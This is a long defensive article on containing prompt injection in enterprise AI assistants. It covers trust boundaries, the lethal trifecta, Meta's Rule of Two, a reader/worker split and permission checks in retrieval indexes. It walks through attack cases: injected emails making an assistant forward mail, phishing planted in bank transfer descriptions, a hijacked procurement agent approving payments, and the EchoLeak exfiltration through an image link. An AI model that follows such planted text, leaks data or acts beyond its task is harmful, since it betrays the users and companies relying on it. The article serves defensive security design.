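# Limiting the reach of prompt injection across LLM providers, retrieval indexes and third-party tools

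## What does an enterprise assistant depend on, and how does an injection get in?

An enterprise AI assistant answers questions and carries out office tasks using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies usually rent the model from an outside provider, connect it to a search system that holds documents written by many people, and let it call services that other firms run.

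Prompt injection is the security weakness that sets these assistants apart from older software. Someone plants instructions in text that reaches the model, and the model follows them. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker never interacts with the assistant but places the instructions in content that the model reads while working, such as an email, a document or a search result. Filters and special training make this rarer, but attackers who adapt to them still succeed. Much of the engineering effort therefore goes into limiting what a successful injection can reach.

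### One request through a sales assistant

Take a sales assistant at an ordinary company. It reads three sources that outsiders can write to: inbound email, the enquiry forms on the company's website, and public web pages. It can look into two private stores, one of customer accounts and one of contracts. It also has three exits, an exit being any channel by which data can leave the organisation. It can send email, it can put links in its answers that the user's screen renders, and it can post in a chat channel that the company shares with a partner firm. (A link counts because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the server behind it.)

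A salesperson asks the assistant to draft a reply to a new enquiry, on terms in line with what similar customers pay. The application, written by the company's developers, assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. At this point the context contains the developers' standing instructions, the salesperson's request and a list of tools. A *tool* is a function or outside service that the assistant can call, for example to read mail or update a record. The application sends the context to a *gateway*, a service that holds the keys to one or more model providers and forwards requests to them. The provider runs the model on its own machines and returns the output.

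The model's first output is usually a request to call a tool, here to fetch the enquiry. The application makes the call, adds the result to the context and sends everything through the gateway again. The next output is a request to search the *retrieval index*, a store of document fragments, and the application adds a few passages from old contracts to the context. In another round, the application may fetch the prospective customer's website. Eventually the model produces a draft, which the application shows on screen or, if the company permits it, sends. A language model that calls tools in a loop like this to carry out a task is an *agent*. Many agents find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that makes it easy to connect to another firm's server.

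By the last round, a single context contains the enquirer's words, the website's text, the contract passages and the developers' instructions, which come from very different people.

| Part | Who runs it | Who can write text that reaches the model through it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The company | Its developers, the employee who asks, and anyone whose text that employee pastes in |
| Gateway | The company or a vendor | Whoever runs it, since requests and replies both pass through |
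| Model provider | An outside firm | The provider, which handles the whole context and produces every output |
| Retrieval index | The company or a hosting firm | Every author of an indexed document, customers and suppliers included |
| Inbox and enquiry forms | The company | Anyone |
| Public web pages | Strangers | The site's owner, and often its commenters |
| Third-party tools | Other firms | The tool's operator, and anyone whose text the tool passes on |

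*Untrusted content* is any text that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They trust the developers' instructions and, with some reservations, what the user types. They treat everything else as untrusted, including files, tool results, saved memory and the output of other agents. They have reservations about user input because an employee may paste in a stranger's text, which then gets the same trust as the employee's own words.

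The strict line makes sense because where a record is stored is a poor guide to who wrote it. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test of the assistant in a digital bank's app. The assistant drew on transaction records, which look like the bank's own data but each include a description written by the person sending the money. By sending a tiny transfer, an outsider could put text into the assistant's context, and the testers showed that an attacker could use this to make the assistant deliver phishing messages. The sales assistant would have the same problem if somebody copied the free text of an enquiry form into a customer account.

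### The route in

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first fully described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that adding retrieval to a model "blurs the line between data and instructions", so fetched text can act on the model much as program code acts on a computer.

Injected text can reach an assistant in several ways. An attacker can leave it on a web page for a search to retrieve, or send it in an email that the assistant will process. A user can also copy a passage from a website into the assistant without noticing the injected text in it. The sales assistant is exposed to all of these. An attacker who uses email or a form doesn't have to rely on a search finding the text, because the assistant's job is to reply to strangers.

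Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on a chat application they built with OpenAI's models, giving it tools for web search, web pages, email, an address book and a simple memory. Every tool returned prepared material, so nothing touched a real system. In one demonstration, an incoming email carried instructions, and the assistant looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, where other assistants might read it. The application failed to separate reading mail from sending it, so a stranger's text could control how the assistant sent mail. They also tested Bing Chat, then a live Microsoft product, which could read the page open in the browser. Its filter normally stopped certain prompts when a user typed them, but let them through when they came from a page.

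These demonstrations used models that are now several generations old, and they show that the attack is possible, not how often it works. Attacks on code-completion tools were much less effective when the planted text sat inside a larger program. The examples are more dated than the description of how an injection gets in. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes the same path into Google's office assistant, through the data or tools the model uses, and adds that an attack may need no input from the user.

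### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

Applications wrap each part of a model's context in role tags that mark it as developer instructions, user request or tool output, and providers train their models to give tool output, such as a retrieved email, no authority. But the tags and the text reach the model in the same stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes, so it may still treat text in an email as an instruction. As the software developer Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

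Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how little role labels affect the way models internally represent text. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same in every copy, the classifier could learn only the trace left by the tag. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in which they had relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If the labels determined that trace, the classifier should have identified the messages as "tool" almost every time. Across four models, it however gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%. In these models, then, text written in the style of a user's request leaves much the same trace as a real request, whatever its label. The four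 models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may do better.

There is also a formal argument that some confusion is unavoidable. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an ideal observer who receives one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds to begin with. The lowest error rate this observer can reach is

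*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the observer still errs 5% of the time. The error vanishes only if there is no overlap at all, and words such as "you" and "should" occur in instructions and documents alike and enter the model as the same numbers.

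This overlap is close to obvious for words as they enter the model. Deeper in the model, where a word's representation also reflects its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it, so the measurements by Ye and colleagues are the stronger evidence there. The theorem rules out only perfect protection, so the failure rate could still be very low. The most important exemption for anyone building an assistant is that the theorem does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

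Security engineers have met this confusion before, most famously with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Early web applications built a query by pasting a visitor's form entry into the text of the command, so a visitor who typed fragments of SQL could change what the command did. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains that prepared statements solved this problem. The program writes the query with empty placeholders, and the database fixes the query's structure before the visitor's entry goes in, so nothing in the entry can become a command. Engineers also contained memory overflows and malicious scripts in web pages mainly by changing the structure of the system, while attempts to recognise bad input repeatedly failed.

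Narisetty and colleagues point out that prepared statements work because SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser separate commands from data. Natural language has no such grammar. A developer can write a template that asks for a summary and leaves a gap for the email, but the model processes the template and email together, with no way to lock the template first. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model contains no data or instructions, only a next token to predict, and that the comparison with SQL is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix.

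Even a perfect parser would not settle which requests from outsiders an assistant should act on. That depends on the company's business. For example, an enquiry that asks for a quote by Friday is an instruction from an outsider, and the sales assistant is supposed to act on it, so marking the text as "data" does not solve the problem.

Researchers are nonetheless trying to build some separation between instructions and data into models. One method, ASIDE, rotates the numbers that represent data, so that the application's labeling of text as data is preserved inside the model. Red Hat considers it promising but unfinished. It also requires extra training, which a company that rents its model may be unable to do. For now, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes, delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful practice, but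 "they do not create a hard security boundary".

### What attackers were doing in 2026

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google's threat researchers looked for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. They used Gemini to sort the hits by intent and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw hits were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and notices meant to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data and some to delete files, and these were crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 over repeated scans.

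Google reported that rise of a third without the underlying counts, so the absolute increase may be small. The scan also misses unfamiliar phrasings, most social media and anything behind a login. Common Crawl can overlook servers that no other page links to, so the academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) added 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. None of these sources covers inboxes or enquiry forms, which are the easiest ways to reach a sales assistant.

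Other findings from the same year suggest that people are starting to see money in the technique. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, though neither they nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found live sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, covered a July report by the security company Proofpoint that closed criminal forums had moved from discussing injection to trading in it, with sellers advertising tools and services by subscription. The advertisements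 are evidence that sellers expect buyers, but weaker evidence that the tools work. All three firms also sell protection, so they have a commercial interest in the threat. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos after Google's study came out, still counted most of the prominent cases as research demonstrations.

### Trust boundaries, blast radius and the lethal trifecta

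If nobody can rely on the model to refuse, the protection has to come from the system around it. A *trust boundary* is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and where software or a person can check them. One lies between the public web and the model's context, and another between the model's output and the outbox. The *blast radius* of an injection is the data it can read or leak and the actions it can cause once it succeeds.

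McKerchar advises companies to assume that an attacker will take over the model and to limit the damage with controls outside it, as security teams learned to do with malware a decade ago. David C reaches a similar conclusion from an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of somebody who lacks them. A language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so a designer should work out the worst that could happen if an attacker controlled the assistant's tools directly.

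For the sales assistant, that means treating the author of any enquiry form as someone who can do whatever the assistant can do. The damage depends on whose privileges the assistant uses. If it can search only the accounts that the salesperson handles, an attacker can reach only those accounts. If it opens the data stores with a single company-wide login, an attacker can reach every contract. A better model would make such an attack less likely, but a successful attack could still expose just as much.

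Willison's *lethal trifecta* is a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent is vulnerable when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker's text can then make it fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this. In the sales assistant, the attacker's instructions can arrive through any of three sources, the data can come from either of two stores, and it can leave through any of three outbound channels. That makes eighteen routes, and closing one outbound channel still leaves twelve.

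Companies often build up this combination unintentionally, one tool at a time. Willison observes that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different makers. Each tool may be harmless alone. But one MCP server for the code-hosting service GitHub had the whole combination by itself, since it could read public issue reports that anyone may file, open private code, and publish changes for others to see. When researchers reported such flaws in finished products, the vendors mostly responded by blocking the route by which data could leave, but no vendor can do that for a company that assembled the combination itself.

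The trifecta tests only for data theft, and an agent that cannot send data out can still corrupt a customer record. The Agents Rule of Two, which McKerchar presents as a generalisation, covers that case by allowing an agent at most two of the following: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to make external changes. Neither rule helps against a false summary that misleads the salesperson who reads it. Both are also hard to follow, because a sales assistant that cannot read enquiries, look up terms or send replies is of little use. McKerchar calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness". A company can keep more of the assistant's usefulness by dividing it into parts, none of which does all three.

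## Where should the trust boundaries be drawn?

Dividing an assistant into parts helps only if the boundaries between them are in the right places. To place them, a designer can assume that an injection can make an agent do anything the agent can do for its user. This is usually too pessimistic, since current models refuse many injections, but a design based on it still holds when the company switches to another model or an attacker finds a new phrasing.

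The assumption also lets a company check the agent's permissions instead of predicting how the model will behave. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, has a useful measure called the "maximum completed effect". This is the most serious outcome an agent can cause before a person or a separate control has to make another decision. For the sales assistant as it stands, that might be emailing a customer's contract to a stranger.

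### Mapping what an injection can reach

The designer lists every source that outsiders can write to and, for each one, every private data store and outbound channel that its text can influence without passing a check. A check is ordinary code or a person that can block a request regardless of what the model concludes. A line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore suspicious emails doesn't count, because it relies on the same model that the attacker has taken over.

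The map has to follow text from one component to the next, including through saved memory and the output of other agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Anyone rating the tool by itself would have missed its connection to the payments, which a map would have shown.

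If the sales assistant handles everything in one context, text from any of the three untrusted sources can make it read either private store and send the data out through any of the three exits. That gives the eighteen leak paths counted earlier (3 × 2 × 3). For example, text in an enquiry form can make the assistant read the contracts and leak them through a link. These numbers are illustrative, and real systems are messier.

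| Design | Untrusted sources | Private stores | Unchecked exits | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one context | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| One context, a person approves each email | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| One context, no access to contracts | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Split: the reader | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split: the worker | 0, apart from one fixed-format field | 2 | 3 | 0 for free text |

An attacker needs only one path, so cutting the number of paths from 18 to 12 doesn't reduce the risk by a third and may hardly reduce it at all. That number is a product, so it reaches zero only when one of its factors does. Removing a single store or guarding a single exit makes the assistant less useful and still leaves an attacker many paths.

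The count includes only leaks. If the company also lets the assistant edit customer accounts, the map has three more paths, one from each source, that end in a corrupted record.

### Splitting the sales assistant

The last two rows of the table describe one assistant made of two model calls. One of them, the *reader*, processes the outsider's email, form or web page, and has no private data and no way to send data out of the system. It is a simple case of a quarantined model, a model call that reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary code fetches the web page for it, because a reader that could choose which addresses to fetch could send requests to an attacker's server. The reader outputs only the subject of the enquiry, as a single field with eight allowed values, such as seven product lines and "other". A few lines of code check the output against this list and discard anything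 not on it.

The *worker* starts with a fresh context. It receives the salesperson's request and the field, can search the accounts and contracts, and can use the exits. The enquirer's words never enter its context. Even the reply address goes straight from the form to the mail program.

An injection can still take over the reader completely, but the attacker can then only make it pick the wrong value. A choice among eight values carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so each record gives an outsider at most 3 bits of influence over the worker. A hundred records give at most 300 bits, but the worker receives them as a hundred product names, which the attacker cannot combine into a sentence.

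A useful assistant would need more than one field. A delivery date within the next year adds about 8.5 bits and a quantity of up to 1,000 adds about 10, for a total of 21.5 bits per record, and none of these fields can hold an instruction. A fifty-character text field for the company's name can, as can a free-text summary of the enquiry, since an attacker who controls the reader also controls what it writes. Adding either would bring back all eighteen paths, even though the diagram would still show two separate boxes.

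The number of bits in a field measures how much an attacker can choose, but it is a poor guide to how much the choice matters. A one-bit field marked "discount approved" could cost the company far more than a three-bit field naming a product line. The designer therefore has to check whether it would be acceptable for an attacker to choose each allowed value, which takes a few minutes when there are eight.

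The split leaves some problems unsolved. An outsider can send one honest enquiry for each product line and compare the replies. If the worker bases its quotes on what similar customers pay, the outsider learns something about those customers' prices without injecting anything. The count is also valid only if nobody outside the company wrote any of the text in the two private stores, which isn't true if they contain a contract that a customer drafted or an enquiry that someone copied into an account. The assistant also becomes less useful, because the worker never sees unusual questions and the salesperson has to read the email and answer those parts by hand.

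### The older principles behind the split

Narisetty and colleagues trace today's defences to principles that security engineers worked out decades ago. One is *least privilege*, which gives each part of a system only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it in a list of design principles in 1975. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two everyday examples of violations: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an attacker can then exploit an outdated approval.

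Least privilege alone would not produce the split. The sales assistant's whole job requires outsiders' text, private data and a way to reply, so a single agent with trimmed permissions could still have all eighteen paths. The designer has to divide the job into smaller tasks so that each part needs less access.

Permissions can also be too coarse to express what the company wants. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for the renewal. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. OpenAI proposes tying authority to the task as well as the agent, with short-lived credentials and a separate approval for new commitments.

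The code that compares the reader's output with the list is a small *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access against a policy. The idea dates from the 1970s and has three requirements.

- **Always invoked.** The check has to sit on every route from the reader to the worker. If the reader can also write to a memory file that the worker later opens, text can bypass the check.
- **Tamper-proof.** Neither model may change the checking code or the list of values. In the same spirit, the six agencies would forbid agents to alter their own privileges and deny them write access to logs.
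- **Small enough to verify.** A person can read a comparison with eight words and be sure what it does. Nobody can do the same with a language model that judges whether a message looks suspicious.

Published advice differs on the last requirement. Narisetty and colleagues conclude from the systems they compared that the gate must not be a model. The six agencies suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, as one layer among several, and would let a group of agents approve moderately important actions. OpenAI accepts a model as a reviewer that flags doubtful cases, but never as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. OpenAI's position seems the soundest, because an attacker may fool two models with the same injected text if both read it, so the second model is not a fully independent check.

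A simple gate is also a good way to detect attacks. Attackers usually have to refine an injection over several attempts, so David C advises companies to log failed tool calls and respond to them. A reader that suddenly starts returning values outside the list would be a similar warning.

The third old idea is Biba's integrity model, which ranks data and components by how far the organisation trusts them. A component that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data, and no component may write to anything above its level. Both rules are needed to stop a component that has read low-trust data from authorising high-trust actions, because the first records the contamination and the second blocks its effect. Under these rules, the single-context assistant may no longer send email in the company's name once it has opened a stranger's enquiry. In the split version, only the reader's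 level drops, and the worker can keep its own.

Information can move to a higher trust level only if something trusted endorses it. The format check is a narrow endorsement because it confirms only that the field contains one of eight harmless words, not that the word is correct.

Biba's model protects data from improper change but does much less to keep it secret. An assistant that has dropped to a stranger's trust level may still read every contract, because the model allows reading upwards. The model prevents a leak only if the designer has classed sending as a high-trust action. Systems that need both kinds of protection therefore keep one label for who could have influenced a piece of data and another for who may see it.

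### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that is quicker to apply than Biba's scale, which few product teams will use to rank their components. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should combine at most two of three properties within a session: exposure to untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally.

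An agent that needs all three without starting a new session with a fresh context should not run autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, by running it in a test environment without real data, or by letting it send unreviewed drafts only to trusted recipients. Each choice suits a different product. A travel assistant has to search the web and know its user's details, so Meta has a person confirm every booking and lets the assistant open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed. A research agent that browses freely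 runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A coding agent that changes live systems without constant supervision receives only text from vetted authors.

An agent may also change its combination partway through. It can start on the open web with no private data and later gain access to internal systems, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate at that moment.

Because the rule applies "within a session", it can miss an injection that passes from one session to another. A session that reads enquiry forms and writes notes has only two of the properties. So does a later session that reads those notes as company data, searches the contracts and sends email. An injection in a form can reach the later session through the notes. This route is recognised in OpenAI's list of attacks to test for, which includes harmful influence that persists across tasks or users. Meta's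 coding agent avoids this problem because the developers filter its sources by author. The rule's protection therefore depends on how well the company knows who wrote the data its sessions read, and the map should cover everything a session leaves behind.

The rule also doesn't account for how much influence an outsider has. Under a literal reading, the worker in the split sales assistant has all three properties, because an outsider influences one of its inputs, if only by 3 bits. For hard cases, Meta advises asking whether an attack can complete the whole chain from untrusted input through private data to an outside effect, and the split assistant passes that test.

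David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads email from strangers could then do only what the company would let a stranger do.

Meta's rule permits an assistant that reads strangers' emails and the company's contracts but cannot send or change anything, while David C's forbids it because no stranger has the right to open the contracts. David C's stricter rule protects the company if it has overlooked a way for data to leave. It also guards against an injection that makes the assistant tell the salesperson that a contract allows a discount when it doesn't, a kind of harm that Meta says its rule doesn't cover. However, the stricter rule prevents any single context from comparing an enquiry with a contract, and such comparisons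 are much of what companies buy these assistants for. For the sales assistant, the stricter rule seems worth this limitation wherever a few fixed fields can carry what the worker needs, and Meta's is a reasonable fallback elsewhere.

### Official guidance and the OWASP lists

Government guidance is less specific about where to draw the boundaries. In August 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published design principles based on *zero trust*, an approach in which no component gets access just because it is inside the organisation's network. Uniandes, a Colombian university that catalogues public AI policies, lists the six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. The paper prescribes no particular technology. The summary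 in ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) stresses limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. A designer could satisfy this guidance with either the split or a well-monitored single agent.

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Its ten risks start with goal hijacking and include tool misuse, privilege abuse and memory poisoning. A team can use the list to decide which risks to look for when mapping its system. The closest it comes to a rule about boundaries is the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege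 because it also limits how much an agent may decide for itself with the access it has.

According to OWASP (2026), the 2026 edition of its older list, which covers language model applications in general, draws on thousands of real incidents and refers readers to the companion list of agentic risks. Prompt injection still ranks first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task requires, rose from sixth to third. The rise reflects how serious practitioners think the threat is.

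The guidance that the six agencies published in May 2026 is the most detailed official advice, and also the most restrictive. It comes close to the split when it recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them and delegated powers that expire. But the agencies also want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could use ordinary automation instead or drop a pointless process altogether. Taken literally, this would rule out a sales assistant that reads contracts, however well its designers had separated its roles.

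### Where they disagree about human approval

| Guidance | What an agent may have | Role of human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Any two of the three properties | The minimum for an agent with all three, unless another reliable check replaces it |
| David C | The privileges of whoever wrote the text it reads | Not mentioned |
| BSI and ANSSI | Access limited to what it needs | Required for critical decisions |
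| OWASP's agentic list | The least autonomy that its task allows | A safeguard, but also something attackers exploit |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Required before high-impact actions |
| OpenAI | Access and time limited to the task | One form of independent check on consequential actions |

The main disagreement is whether a person's approval can replace a boundary. Meta holds that it can, and accepts an agent with all three properties on that basis. The six agencies treat approval as an addition to strict limits on what the agent does. David C puts the most weight on safeguards in ordinary code and does not mention approval, but says that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The omission probably isn't a rejection of approval, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, where David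 C works, co-wrote the guidance of May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice after the first wave of agent incidents, recommending in an August notice about one of them that people review and approve what agents do.

The agencies say that the system's designers or operators must decide in advance when approval is necessary, and never leave that decision to the agent. Otherwise, an agent under an attacker's control would treat its next action as too routine to need approval.

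The best reason to doubt human approval as a safeguard is one of the ten risks on OWASP's list, that an agent's confident, polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions (Sotiropoulos et al.). Meta similarly acknowledges that a compliant design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. OpenAI suggests showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the record it touches and the destination, where many systems would show only the name of a familiar service. These details should help a reviewer catch a payment to an unknown account, but they help less with a long email in which one sentence comes from another customer's contract.

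Approval also covers only the step that the person reviews. OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message does not undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records, or stop those records from leaving by another permitted path. In the sales assistant, requiring approval for every email leaves unchecked the twelve paths that use links and the chat channel. Extending approval to all three exits would cover all eighteen paths, but each would then depend on a busy salesperson noticing what was wrong.

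After the split, the same salesperson has an easier job. An outsider's influence on the worker's draft is limited to one product line, so the salesperson is mostly looking for ordinary mistakes, and a careless click does less harm. Approval works better here than at the end of an undivided assistant. The split also matters for unsupervised work. Meta admits that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background, and is looking into other AI agents as overseers, which brings back the problem of using a model as the gate. If the salesperson's company wants enquiries answered overnight, it has to rely on the split and on a short list of replies that the worker may send without approval.

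## How can a retrieval index be kept from spreading an injection?

Splitting the sales assistant protects its worker only while the stores it searches contain no text written by outsiders. Most companies' stores contain plenty of it, such as contracts that customers drafted and supplier price lists saved in a shared folder, and any search can bring some of that text into the worker's context.

Indexing also lets an injection affect more people over a longer period. An injected email in one person's inbox threatens that person's assistant, but if a company indexes the email for everyone, its text can be retrieved months later for any employee whose question happens to match it.

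### From document to context

This way of answering questions from a store of documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program first collects documents from mailboxes, shared folders and databases, usually under an account that can read all of them. It splits each document into fragments, each perhaps a sentence or a page long. An embedding model then converts each fragment into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that works like a map position, so that texts about similar things lie close together. The program stores the embeddings and fragments in a database.

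When an employee asks a question, the application embeds the question as well and searches for the nearest fragments. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

where *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* that of a fragment. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and lower when they have less in common. The application places the best few fragments, often five, in the model's context. Many systems first run a *reranker*, a slower model that reads the question together with each of perhaps a hundred candidates and picks the final five.

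The formula doesn't include who wrote a fragment or who may read it, so the database has to store those facts in separate fields next to the embedding, and ordinary code has to act on them.

| Step | Check available |
|---|---|
| Collect | Leave out sources the assistant doesn't need, and record who could have written each document and who may read it |
| Split | Copy both records to every fragment, and strip text that a human reader could not see |
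| Embed | Little to check, but whoever runs the embedding model receives the full text |
| Store | Keep outsiders' text in a separate index, and let only the collecting program write to either |
| Search | Exclude fragments the employee may not read before ranking the rest |
| Place in context | Confirm permissions with the original system, and mark any outsider's text as such |

### Recording who could have written a fragment

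The record has to cover everyone who *could* have written the text, so a shared folder that a partner firm can edit is untrusted even if employees wrote every file now in it.

It also has to rest on facts that the writer of the text cannot fake. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a scheme for checking agents' tool calls. The software accepts a sender's identity only if the mail system has authenticated it, and ignores any claim of origin in the message itself. It also separates the fields that a platform fills in from the free text in the same record. Both methods can be applied to an index. The collecting program can take the author from the login that saved a file or from the verified sender of an email, but never from a signature at the bottom of the page. In a customer account, it can mark the credit limit as internal because only the finance team can set it, but it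 cannot do the same for the notes field, where people paste things.

Anything a model writes from an outsider's document, such as a summary, must carry the same mark as the document. Otherwise an injection that survives summarising would be retrieved as company text. These marks can serve as the integrity labels that stricter designs use to decide what an agent may do next. However, the marks fail for any source that the collecting program labels wrongly.

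### Separate indexes

The simplest use of the record is to build one index for text that only employees could have written and another for everything else, and to let the worker search only the first. An attacker then gains nothing by tuning a planted document to match a question, because the search never compares the document with the question.

A single index with a filter on the author field gives the same result as two indexes, as long as every query includes the filter. Two indexes are safer because, if the worker's credentials don't give it access to the outsiders' index, forgetting a line of code causes an error instead of a leak.

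The separation leaves the sales assistant with less information, since the worker can no longer read contracts that customers drafted, and their terms are part of what "similar customers pay". The company can recover much of this information by treating contracts as it treats enquiries, adding only checked, fixed-format fields such as the price, the end date and the payment period to the internal index. Unusual clauses are left out of the index, so anyone who needs them has to open the contract.

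### Permissions before the search, and again after it

Because the collecting program can read everything, the index contains documents that most employees are not allowed to see. The application has to apply each employee's permissions, and it matters when it does so. Suppose a salesperson asks what payment terms are normal for mid-sized customers, and the documents in the whole index rank as follows.

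| Rank | Fragment | Similarity | May the salesperson read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract from another region | 0.91 | No |
| 2 | Contract from another region | 0.89 | No |
| 3 | Contract with the salesperson's own customer | 0.88 | Yes |
| 4 | Board paper on late payments | 0.86 | No |
| 5 | Contract from another region | 0.85 | No |
| 6 | Contract with the salesperson's own customer | 0.84 | Yes |
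| 7 | Contract with the salesperson's own customer | 0.82 | Yes |
| 8 | Payment policy, open to all staff | 0.81 | Yes |
| 9 | Contract with the salesperson's own customer | 0.79 | Yes |

An application that filters after searching fetches the results ranked 1 to 5, deletes four, and leaves the model with one contract from which to describe what is normal. If it filters first, the model gets the results ranked 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which include the policy that answers the question.

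The loss is worse for people with narrow access. If an employee may read a share *p* of the index, and permission is independent of similarity, a top-*k* search leaves an average of *kp* fragments they may read, and none with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. For someone who may read a tenth of the index, a top-5 search leaves an average of 0.5 fragments, and 59% of searches leave none.

Developers who notice incomplete answers tend to fetch fifty fragments instead of five. This improves the answers, but it also brings more forbidden text into the application before the filter removes it. That text can end up in logs, in a cache, or at an outside firm that runs the reranker. Filtering late also lets attackers sabotage searches. Someone who can add documents can fill the top five results with text that the filter then removes, so the employee gets no results.

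Filtering first can rely on outdated permissions, because the index holds only a copy of them. The salesperson may have moved to another region this morning, or the legal team may have restricted a contract an hour ago. So the application should check permissions for the five selected fragments again in the original system, just before placing them in the context. It must run these checks under the employee's identity, since the collecting account is allowed to read everything and would pass every check.

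These two checks limit an injection's reach to what one employee is allowed to read. They don't block the planted text itself, because employees are allowed to read emails they receive from strangers.

### EchoLeak

An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how much can go wrong at that point. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chat history. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal data from it by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack.

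External email went into the same pool as internal documents. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email covered, the search returned the email alongside internal files. The email's instructions led the model to pick the most sensitive information in its context and write it into an image's web address. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

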